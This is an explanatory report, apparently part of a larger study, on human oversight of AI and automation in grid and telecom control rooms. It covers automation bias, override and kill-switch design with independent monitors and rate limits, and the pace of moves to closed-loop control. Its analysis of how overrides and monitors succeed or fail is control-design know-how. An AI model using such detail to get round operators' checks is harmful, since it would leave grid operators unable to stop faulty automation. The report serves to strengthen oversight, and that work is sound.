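In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) tested an AI adviser in a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The pilot study had one participant, an expert in contingency analysis, so its results cannot show how control-room operators in general would behave, but it measured what happened in unusual detail.

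The participant worked through seven emergencies on a simulated grid: three easy, three of medium difficulty and one hard. Each emergency appeared at least once with the adviser and once without it. The adviser, ACAT, used a neural network to suggest ways to prevent overloads and voltage problems. It was an early prototype, at level 3 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness. The participant could ignore it and follow the written procedures instead.

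In four of the seven emergencies, the participant took longer with the adviser. After the loss of a transformer, the job took almost twice as long, even though the participant had already solved the same problem without help. Two of the three faster results came from easy scenarios, and in one of these the participant remembered the solution. The researchers found no statistically significant effect on time.

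Some of the delay came from the way ACAT presented its advice. It identified places by number, but control-room operators know substations by name, so the participant had to translate. It also too often suggested cutting off customers, which the participant never needed to do to solve a scenario. It did not suggest ordinary remedies such as switching lines or starting idle plants.

In five scenarios, the participant's average trust ratings on a five-point scale were between 1.73 and 2.29 for the adviser, ACAT, and between 3.00 and 3.33 for the written procedures. The participant may have been wrong to trust ACAT so little, because it sometimes helped. In the transformer case, the final solution with ACAT needed much less change to the grid, scoring 182 on the researchers' scale, compared with 369 on the first attempt without ACAT and 285 on a repeat.

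The participant's own judgement also failed once. In a scenario with a risk of voltage collapse, the participant found a complete solution in study mode, where changes do not affect the simulated live grid. On the live console, the participant left out the step of switching a reactor, confident that the other steps would be enough, but a violation remained. Even so, the participant gave the highest possible rating for performance in every scenario. An automatic comparison between the tested plan and the commands sent would have caught the omission.

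The workload results were harder to interpret. Heart-rate variability, which tends to fall when someone is thinking hard, indicated more effort with the adviser in three of the six scenarios with usable data, but questionnaires showed little difference. A company that relied only on questionnaires might miss some of the extra work a new tool creates.

A larger group could separate these effects from one person's habits. TenneT's test of GridOptions had eight control-room operators, but it included no bad advice. An experiment on whether operators can supervise AI needs enough participants and some recommendations they should reject.

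### When people trust too much

Distrust like this participant's, or the early reluctance of Swissgrid's staff, may fade as software improves, and over-reliance can then become the bigger danger. The best experiments on over-reliance come from other jobs in which trained people monitor automated systems.

Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman tested experienced air traffic controllers with software that warned of aircraft on conflicting paths. When the software was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lighter mental workload. When it missed a conflict, they were worse at detecting that conflict than when they worked without the software. Using the software had apparently changed how closely they watched the traffic.

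Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues put 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator and introduced faults that the automation did not announce. The pilots missed about half of them. When they received a false warning of an engine fire, nearly all shut the engine down, although other instruments showed it was healthy. Some later remembered signs of fire that had never appeared. A person's honest account of an approval may therefore be wrong, which is a strong reason to keep automatic records.

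Neither group ran a power grid. Pilots and air traffic controllers often have seconds to act, while a grid planner may have an hour. But during a fault, alarms and advice in a control room create similar conditions. Professional experience did not protect the pilots.

A real blackout shows the same weakness. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy stopped working shortly after 2:14 p.m. Control-room operators had no independent signal that it had failed, and they took the lack of alarms as a sign that the grid was healthy. Over the next hour and a half, three important lines failed and people at other companies telephoned to report trouble, but the staff did not recognise the danger in time. The resulting blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

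Good average accuracy doesn't remove this risk. In an illustration by Dziho, a machine learning model classified 45 points on a test grid as normal or likely to have voltage trouble, and was right 84 percent of the time. It flagged 18 points, 16 of them correctly, but missed 5 of the 21 that were at risk. A person who checked every flagged point would correct both false alarms but still overlook the five at-risk points the model missed.

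How well people supervise also depends on the kind of help the software gives. Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that more automation generally improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when it failed. This harm was most likely once the software went from analysing information to choosing the action. By that measure, an assistant that groups related alarms is safer than one that recommends which switch to open, even if a person approves both.

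### Loss of skill

People can take over from automation only if they still know how to do the job. Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hands-on flying skills were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

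Selecting a switch and sending a command, the control-room equivalent of steering an aircraft, takes little skill. Predicting where the power will go afterwards is difficult. If software makes that prediction every day, operators may still know which buttons to press but have no quick way to tell whether a proposed action is sensible. The study of pilots is only indirect evidence for this, and the ACAT experiment was too short to measure loss of skill.

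Training can help people supervise automation. J. Elin Bahner and colleagues had 24 volunteers run a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Those who experienced occasional wrong diagnoses during training checked the software's later advice more thoroughly. Just telling people that software can fail may not have the same effect. A grid operator could plant bad recommendations in its training simulator and measure how many the staff reject.

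### What a human veto is worth

The case for human authority is strongest when a decision depends on something missing from the software's data, such as a failing pump or a crew still on a line. People can also notice when a situation no longer resembles the one the designers planned for. In the ACAT experiment's hard scenario, the usual contingency analysis program failed to find a solution, and the participant had to reason from the procedures and whatever advice was available.

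People can also be slow and overloaded, and they may approve by habit. Suppose a control-room operator receives 40 recommendations a shift and one in 500 is dangerous. The operator will see a dangerous one about once every 12 shifts and, after hundreds of good ones, may understandably approve it too quickly. If the software improves and only one in 5,000 is dangerous, the operator will see one about every 125 shifts and get even less practice rejecting them.

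A second check is most useful when it relies on different information. If software makes a dangerous recommendation once in 100 cases and a reviewer independently misses one in ten of them, a dangerous action gets through in one of every 1,000 cases. But if both rely on the same wrong breaker reading, the reviewer may miss almost every error it causes, and the rate stays near one in 100. Telephoning the substation would be more useful in that situation than having a second person look at the same screen.

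Accountability is a separate argument for human approval, because a person can explain a decision, lose a certificate or face discipline. But a company can be held responsible even if no person approved the action. NERC can fine a company more than 1 million dollars a day for each violation, whether an employee or a program caused it. Ordered load shedding is a harder case, because people who lose power may reasonably want a person to have made that choice, even if a program would have made the same one.

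Responsibility may also make people more careful, although the evidence is mixed. In the experiment with pilots, telling some participants that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who already felt responsible checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Simply adding a signature to an approval form may therefore do little to make people more careful.

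The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for situations where the nearest person takes the blame for a system they had little control over, much as part of a car absorbs a crash. A control-room operator with ten seconds to approve a 30-step switching plan would be in that position. If the plan was prepared the evening before, and the operator has the evidence on screen and time to run another simulation, it is fair to hold the operator responsible, and the veto is a much better safeguard.

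### An override that works in time

Gartner (2026), a technology research and advisory company, recommends a secure kill switch or other override that only authorised operators can use for all critical infrastructure where software acts without approval. It also recommends testing changes on a full-scale digital twin and monitoring the software, with a way to roll changes back.

Gartner predicts that misconfigured AI will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Its press release gives no probability or calculation, so the prediction is better read as a warning than as a forecast. In its example, a model misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and cuts off whole regions. The software could do this only if it had permission to disconnect that many customers, so limiting its permissions would guard against this before an override was needed.

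An override helps only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act + time for equipment to respond < time until serious harm

Suppose a faulty controller in an area with 1,000 MW of wind power wrongly curtails another 20 MW every two seconds. A control-room operator needs 20 seconds to notice, 40 to work out the cause and 10 to stop the controller. In those 70 seconds, the controller curtails 700 MW. If a separate program limits it to 60 MW a minute, the total is only about 70 MW. The limit gives the operator time to stop the controller before it curtails most of the area's wind power.

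The limit and the alarm should not depend on the controller they check, as FirstEnergy's silent alarm failure showed. A separate device could compare the total curtailment with the line flows and sound an alarm if power is falling for no reason. The stop command also needs its own route to the equipment. If it travels through the same server as the faulty orders, a frozen server could block it.

Engineers have to define what "stopped" means for each system. When stopped, a controller that is limiting wind power could leave its last commands in place, release the wind farms gradually to avoid a new overload, or hand over to a simple fixed rule. Stopping automatic generation control is safe only if another controller takes over or staff can phone the plants to adjust their output until it returns. The override should also let people stop one zone or function without switching off healthy systems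 elsewhere.

Restricting access to the override can slow its use in an emergency. An attacker who obtained it could disable protection across a region, so it needs strong authentication. But if only a manager at home is authorised to use it, the time limit will pass before anyone reaches them. Every shift should include at least one authorised person, with a control that works when the ordinary login system is down. Requiring a second person's approval makes sense for restarting the software, when there is usually time to talk, but it could delay an emergency stop by a minute, which is too long.

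Companies can test whether supervision works by introducing a harmless simulated fault during a drill and timing how long staff take to reach a safe state after the first wrong order. If staff take 70 seconds and serious harm would begin after 30, more reminders to stay alert will not make them fast enough. The company must slow the controller down, reduce what it may do, or have another automatic device stop it.

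## How fast decisions are passing to machines

By November 2025, Swissgrid's Autopilot was making 96 percent of the company's balancing-energy activations. Figures like this are the best guide to how quickly people are handing decisions to software, because they count actions and cover a single type of decision. Few companies publish them. Most available figures are either counts of companies that use a tool or autonomy levels that companies have assigned themselves.

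### What to count

A direct measure would be this ratio, calculated every year for each type of decision:

closed-loop share = actions carried out without approval ÷ all actions of that type

The closed-loop share can be misleading when it combines different types of decision. Suppose that each month a telecom operator's software makes 9,000 antenna adjustments by itself and its engineers approve 1,000 router changes. The closed-loop share is 90 percent. If the software starts making 40,000 antenna adjustments a month, the share rises to almost 98 percent, but engineers still approve every router change and have handed over no new decisions.

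Even a ratio for one type of decision needs context. Swissgrid's software acts alone only up to a threshold, so the other 4 percent of activations may include the largest. A low automated share can also exaggerate human control. If engineers approve 999 of every 1,000 recommendations within seconds, letting the software act without approval would change little in practice. Companies would also need to publish how often people reject the software's advice.

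Adoption figures don't measure how fast decisions are passing to machines. Fierce Network reports that 32 percent of telecom operators had introduced generative AI into network operations by early 2026. An operator counts towards that figure whether it uses a chatbot to summarise fault tickets or software to restart routers.

STL Partners' *China Mobile* reports that a fault-management system built with Huawei fixes all software faults on the IP network in closed loop. But in Guangdong, failed physical ports accounted for 59 percent of IP fault tickets, so the share of all IP faults it fixes this way must be much lower. Some telecom operators estimate that enough automation would let them resolve 95 percent of trouble tickets without people. That share is the right quantity to measure, but the 95 percent is an estimate of what is possible rather than a measured result.

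In the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks*, Michael Hanson, a senior director at the American operator Verizon, says that people stay involved while an action's results are unpredictable. Once the data show that the action consistently works, Verizon moves it to closed loop, where it runs without human approval, and monitors it. A dated list of these moves, with the number of actions in each, would show how fast Verizon is passing decisions to machines.

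### Two points in a year

TM Forum has surveyed telecom operators about autonomy since 2020. No respondent reported having reached Level 3 at the beginning of 2020, according to *Autonomous networks* (Webb and Bushaus, 2024). By late 2024, 19 percent put their company at Level 3 or above, and 21 percent did so in the survey TM Forum published in March 2026.

The two-point rise, from about 21 of 111 people to 26 of 125, is too small to be evidence of a real change. Even if both groups had been random samples, the margin of error on the change would be about ten points either way, so the true share could have fallen, or risen by much more than two points. Many of the respondents also change from one survey to the next. The longer trend is clearer, with the share rising from zero to about a fifth in six years, or 3 to 4 points a year.

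That is far slower than the industry expected. In the 2024 survey, 68 percent of respondents predicted that their companies would be at Level 3 or above in 2026. The 2026 survey came early in the year, but companies could hardly close a 47-point gap by December.

Counts of validated scenarios look more favorable. TM Forum presented 37 certifications in November 2025, and Telecoms Tech News puts the count in June 2026 at 40 validations across 17 telecom operators. It is unclear whether these are running totals, which would mean progress almost stopped after November, or separate rounds, which would make the total much higher. They are therefore a poor basis for calculating a growth rate.

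Forty validations also cover only a small share of the work that telecom operators do. TM Forum selected 20 scenarios for 2025 to 2027, so 17 companies could receive 340 validations, of which forty would be at most 12 percent. Some validated scenarios fall short of Level 4. Bain lists validated scores of 3.8 and 3.6 for fault management at AIS in Thailand, and 3.6 at STC in Saudi Arabia.

Bain's averages for individual tasks are more informative because they show where people have kept control. The companies' self-assessments average 3.9 for saving energy, 2.7 for managing faults and 1.9 for changing the network's configuration. The scores fall roughly as the damage a mistake could do rises. Webb and Bushaus quote a network director at a British telecom operator who likewise says that companies automate the radio network first and are more cautious with the core because the risks there are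 higher.

Bain also found that the average score for tested scenarios rose by about 1.1 points, to 3.7, between 2024 and 2025. But companies choose which scenarios to test, and the average will rise if more of them submit their best work. Repeated scores for the same task at the same company are better evidence. For example, AIS's score for handling faults in its radio network rose from 3.2 in October 2024 to 3.8 in November 2025.

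### Why the surveys disagree

Other surveys give very different shares:

| Survey | Who answered | What they rated | At Level 3 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| TM Forum, 2024 | 111 people at 82 companies | The company overall | 19% |
| TM Forum, 2026 | 125 people at 80 companies | The company overall | 21% |
| IBM, 2025 | 200 executives in six countries | Their organisation | 28% |
| Heavy Reading, 2024 | Telecom operators | Each part of the network separately | 46% on average |
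| Accenture, 2026 | 250 executives | Their company | At most 21% |

The Heavy Reading figures come from *Leveling Up with Autonomous Network Operations*. The last row is derived from Fierce Network's *Accenture*, where Accenture's Tejas Rao puts roughly 79 percent of telecom operators at Level 0 or 1.

Much of the disagreement arises because some respondents rated their network as a whole and others rated each part separately. Suppose a company has one part of its network at Level 4, two at Level 2 and two at Level 1. Its average is Level 2, so it would not count as Level 3 in the IBM or TM Forum surveys. In a survey that rates each part separately, a fifth of its network would count as Level 3 or higher. The company would also be among the 20 percent of telecom operators that, according to Bain, report Level 4 or 5 in selected domains.

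Survey respondents don't always interpret the question as intended. In TM Forum's 2024 survey, 5 percent claimed Level 4. Webb and Bushaus consider this highly unlikely for whole companies and suspect that some respondents meant a single domain or process. In the Heavy Reading survey, an average of 10 percent claimed Level 5. IBM found nobody at that level a year later, so the 10 percent probably took "full automation" to mean something much weaker.

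The samples also differ. More than 60 percent of TM Forum's respondents in 2024 worked for companies with 25 million subscribers or fewer, which have less money for automation. IBM surveyed executives in the United States, Britain, Germany, India, Singapore and Australia, but not in China, where China Mobile has some of the most advanced projects. These executives were responsible for network operations, technology strategy or automation, so they may have judged their own work generously.

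Accenture's figures are the hardest to interpret. *The network that thinks for every customer* (2026) places most telecom operators in the "intermediate stages" of the scale, but it uses that term for Levels 0 and 1, the two lowest. It also reports that one in three expects to have "conditional to highly autonomous" networks by 2030, and labels these Levels 4 and 5. TM Forum uses those names for Levels 3 and 4. If the executives answered by name rather than by number, their forecast is one level lower than Accenture's labels indicate.

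The averages differ much less than the headline shares. IBM's average is 1.9, and the answers to TM Forum's 2024 survey average about 1.6. The panel in TelecomTV's *Evolution of network automation* (2026) put most telecom operators between 1.5 and 1.8. A typical company is therefore slightly below Level 2, where people still make the decisions. TM Forum's statement that most are between Levels 2 and 3 looks too high.

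Telecom operators' public claims may be even more generous. Kailem Anderson of Blue Planet, which sells automation software, said in Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026) that operators claim Level 3 or 4 in public but give a different account in private. Blue Planet benefits if customers believe they are behind, but the low survey averages fit Anderson's account.

### Earlier targets and what happened

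Telecom companies have set targets for Level 4 for long enough to compare some of them with the results.

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| In 2020, about 40% of TM Forum's respondents saw a clear path to Level 4 within four years | In 2024, 5% claimed to have reached it |
| China Mobile aimed for Level 4 by 2025 | It had publicised 13 Level 4 scenarios by June 2025 and reported 21 in June 2026 |
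| By November 2024, 14 telecom operators had announced plans for Level 4 in some operations by 2025 | Some succeeded, but early attempts had limited success overall |
| In 2024, 68% of TM Forum's respondents expected to be at Level 3 or above in 2026 | In early 2026, 21% were |

China Mobile's target became more specific over time. Its chairman, Yang Jie, announced in a TM Forum case study (2021) that the company aimed to reach Level 4 by 2025. In TM Forum's *China Mobile aims for widespread network autonomy by 2025*, the researcher Lingli Deng said the target covered "almost all the services" the company provided. The company's average level was then 2.85, and its 31 regional branches were developing at different speeds.

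By that standard, the company missed its target. Developing Telecoms' *DTW 2026* (2026) reports that China Mobile had 21 scenarios at Level 4 in June 2026 and planned to reach 38 within three years. With 17 of its chosen scenarios still to automate, it had not automated almost everything by 2025. But the number has grown from eight in 2024. The company added eight scenarios between June 2025 and June 2026, and at that rate it would reach 38 in a little over two years.

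Serberis (2024), in *The whole telecoms industry can learn from CSPs*, counted 14 telecom operators with 2025 targets. These targets were easier to meet than broader ones because they covered only some operations, and a company could meet its target with a single scenario. Even so, van der Lande (2025), in *Autonomous networks*, judged in March that early attempts had achieved limited success. Telecoms Tech News considers the industry on schedule with selected scenarios, which is a fair assessment of the narrow targets but doesn't apply to the broad ones.

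The expected date for broad success keeps getting later. In 2020, many respondents thought they could reach Level 4 in four years. In 2024, 81 percent expected to reach it by 2030, six years away. Webb and Bushaus blame optimism bias, the tendency to overestimate the chance of good outcomes, because respondents have made the same mistake year after year.

Other forecasts are more cautious. Capgemini (2024) found that 16 percent of telecom operators expected to reach Level 4 overall by 2028, and 1 percent expected to reach Level 5. In the IBM survey, 22 percent expected Level 4 by 2028. Among Accenture's respondents, 22 percent expected Level 4 by 2030 and 10 percent expected Level 5. Given the record so far, even these forecasts may be too high for whole companies.

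Some companies may also choose to stay at a lower level of autonomy. The IBM Institute for Business Value finds that many parts of telecom networks stay at Level 3 because gaps in the data or regulatory limits outweigh the extra return from Level 4. Roberto Kung, a senior manager at Orange, says the company chooses the right level for each domain and sees no sense in forcing Level 4 everywhere. Deng doubts that working networks will ever reach Level 5, because telecom operators will not want to exclude people entirely.

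### Grid decisions with a date

Power grids have no shared autonomy scale, so the evidence consists of individual cases. The best-documented moves are these:

| Date | Decision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2018 | Switching after feeder faults, at an unnamed customer of GE Vernova | Advisory mode on a few feeders | Closed loop on more than 1,000 feeders |
| June 2021 | Restoring customers when a substation loses supply, at Alabama Power | Control-room operators telephoned and planned the switching | Closed loop |
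| April or May 2025 | Buying balancing energy, at Swissgrid | Advisory mode from May 2024 | Closed loop up to a threshold |
| Late 2024 | Switching after faults on Redstone Arsenal's 46-kilovolt grid | Advisory mode, then automatic isolation only | Full closed loop planned "soon" |

RTE's zone controllers, whose number grew from three to 15 in two years, also act in closed loop. They are a less clear example of people giving up a decision, because simple automatic rules already curtailed some of the plants.

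For other decisions, the most recent evidence still has a person in charge:

| Latest evidence | Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Cutting load to relieve several overloads at once, at PJM | A control-room operator verifies the software's plan |
| April 2025 | Switching shunt reactors in Spain | Control-room operators |
| October 2025 | Choosing the next day's topology, at TenneT | Control-room operators, with software advice |
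| May 2026 | Choosing topology actions with Elia's software, in trials at two European grid operators | Planning staff |

No grid operator appears to have announced closed-loop control of ordered load shedding, wildfire shutoffs or re-energising a line after lockout. In October 2026, PJM's Khan still ruled out autonomous operation of the grid.

Decisions have passed to machines mainly where companies can limit or correct the damage from a mistake, as they can with balancing energy and single feeders.

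Swissgrid is the only case here with start dates for both advisory mode and closed loop, and it moved from one to the other in about a year. That is fast for a grid operator, but one case isn't enough to establish a typical speed. The introduction at Redstone Arsenal had more stages, including the isolation-only mode, and Smith and colleagues suggest that other FLISR projects could benefit from the same stages.

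The tables probably overstate progress. Companies like to announce new automation, but a control room has no reason to announce that it switched its FLISR software back to manual after a bad storm. In Oracle's software, this takes only a change of mode. A regulator that wanted to track which decisions machines make would have to collect records of returns to manual control as well as new automation.

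### How many customers have automatic switching

Companies publish their FLISR coverage, which varies widely. In the United States, self-healing equipment serves about 82 percent of Duke Energy Florida's customers, while National Grid's schemes cover about 9 percent of its New York customers. Pacific Gas & Electric has installed FLISR on about 30 percent of its circuits.

In Canada, Toronto Hydro is still installing remote-controlled switches and expects a self-healing grid in 2030 or later, so the share of its customers under fully automatic fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR) is probably close to zero. These shares are for single companies and vary widely within the United States alone, so treating any of them as a national figure would be misleading.

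The figures also measure different things. A city circuit can serve many more customers than a rural one, so a company that automates its busiest 30 percent of circuits may cover half its customers.

The share of customers covered by fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR) software is higher than the share of faults the software handles alone. A feeder can have FLISR in manual mode, and automatic plans sometimes fail. In early 2022, Alabama Power's software covered 82 percent of customers and completed 83 percent of its plans. At those rates, it would act successfully for only about 68 percent of customers.

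National Grid's coverage rose from 6.4 to about 9 percent in the year to March 2025. At that rate, installation would take about 20 years to reach the company's goal of 60 percent. Duke's coverage is much higher, so money and priorities probably matter more than the technology.

### Gartner's 40 percent

Gartner (2025) predicted on 15 January that 40 percent of power companies and utilities would deploy "AI-driven operators" in their control rooms by 2027. Gartner doesn't define the term, so the prediction doesn't necessarily mean that software will soon replace the people on shift. The press release's headline refers only to "AI adoption" and applies the 40 percent to control rooms instead of companies.

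The forecast is plausible if any AI tool counts. A utility could qualify by using AI to forecast demand or summarise alarms, and many control rooms already use machine-learning forecasts. If an "AI-driven operator" has to choose and carry out actions in place of a person, the forecast looks very unlikely. Swissgrid's Autopilot would qualify for one task, but the topology tools and language-model assistants in transmission control rooms would not, because people make the final decision. In North America, NERC also requires certified people in real-time positions on the bulk grid.

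The count is even more uncertain because it depends on whether ordinary FLISR (fault location, isolation and service restoration) is classed as AI. FLISR acts without approval on many feeders, but the best-documented systems use fixed rules and power-flow calculations. Counting them as AI could bring the total much closer to 40 percent without any new technology.

Spending plans are weak evidence that software will take over decisions. In a press release, Gartner reports that 94 percent of chief information officers at power companies and utilities planned to spend more on AI in 2025, by an average of 38.3 percent. That money could go to customer service, maintenance or office software, or to control-room tools that only give advice.

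Gartner's own recommendations also suggest a more modest change. It advises companies to train control-room staff to oversee AI, interpret its output and keep thinking critically, which would make little sense if AI were about to replace those staff. To test the forecast in 2027, someone would have to choose a definition and count the companies that meet it.

### What automation does to outage records

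Outage statistics might seem a simple way to find out whether the shift to software has helped. But automation also changes which outages enter the statistics. Smith and colleagues cite the standard that American utilities commonly use, IEEE 1366, which classes an unplanned interruption as sustained if it lasts more than five minutes. Shorter ones are momentary. The best-known reliability figures include only sustained interruptions:

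- SAIFI = sustained customer interruptions ÷ customers served
- SAIDI = customer-minutes of sustained interruption ÷ customers served
- CAIDI = SAIDI ÷ SAIFI, the average length of a sustained interruption

On the earlier feeder with three sections of 1,000 customers each, customers in the damaged section wait 180 minutes for a repair. Customers in the other two sections wait 60 minutes if people switch by hand, or one minute with FLISR.

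| | By hand | By software in one minute |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who lose power | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Sustained interruptions | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Momentary interruptions | 0 | 2,000 |
| Customer-minutes in the sustained record | 300,000 | 180,000 |
| Average sustained interruption | 100 minutes | 180 minutes |

The number of sustained interruptions falls by two thirds and the average interruption becomes 80 percent longer, although just as many people lose power and nobody waits longer than before. A manager who saw only one of these figures would think either that faults had become much rarer or that repairs had become slower.

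The five-minute limit also exaggerates small differences in speed. If the software took six minutes instead of one, 3,000 interruptions would count as sustained, with an average length of 64 minutes. That is three times as many as with the faster software, but the average is much shorter. Great Britain counts interruptions of three minutes or longer, so a four-minute interruption would count there but would not count as sustained in the United States.

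American rules require telecom operators to report outages that last at least 30 minutes and exceed a certain size. If software repairs a fault in 20 minutes instead of 40, the operator no longer has to report the outage, even though customers lost service.

Automation also changes the work left for people. Suppose a control room handles 80 simple faults a year in 30 minutes each and 20 difficult ones in 120 minutes each, for an average of 48 minutes. If software takes over all the simple faults, the average for the people rises to 120 minutes. Comparing the new average with the old one would make people seem slower when they are not, and make the software look better than it is.

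Even a longer comparison couldn't show how the grid would have performed without people, because the old outage record includes both the good and bad effects of their decisions. A control-room operator who notices a false reading and cancels a dangerous switching plan may prevent a blackout, which then never appears in the outage statistics. People also make some outages worse, and Smith and colleagues cite research that operators' decisions after unplanned events can harm reliability.

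The first few years after a utility removes the human approval step can make the software look safer than it is. If there is no major blackout for three years, the software may be safe, or the rare situation in which a person would have stopped it may not have occurred yet. Evidence about routine faults comes quickly, but evidence about the largest failures can take decades.

Utilities can compare old and new outage records more fairly by recording the exact length of every interruption, even those of a few seconds, and applying the same duration cutoff to both sets. Many older records lack the short interruptions, so some past figures can't be recalculated. For new projects, a utility could install fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR) software on similar feeders in a random order and compare those with and without it during the same storms. It would also have to log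 each plan that a person rejected and simulate what would have happened if the software had carried it out.
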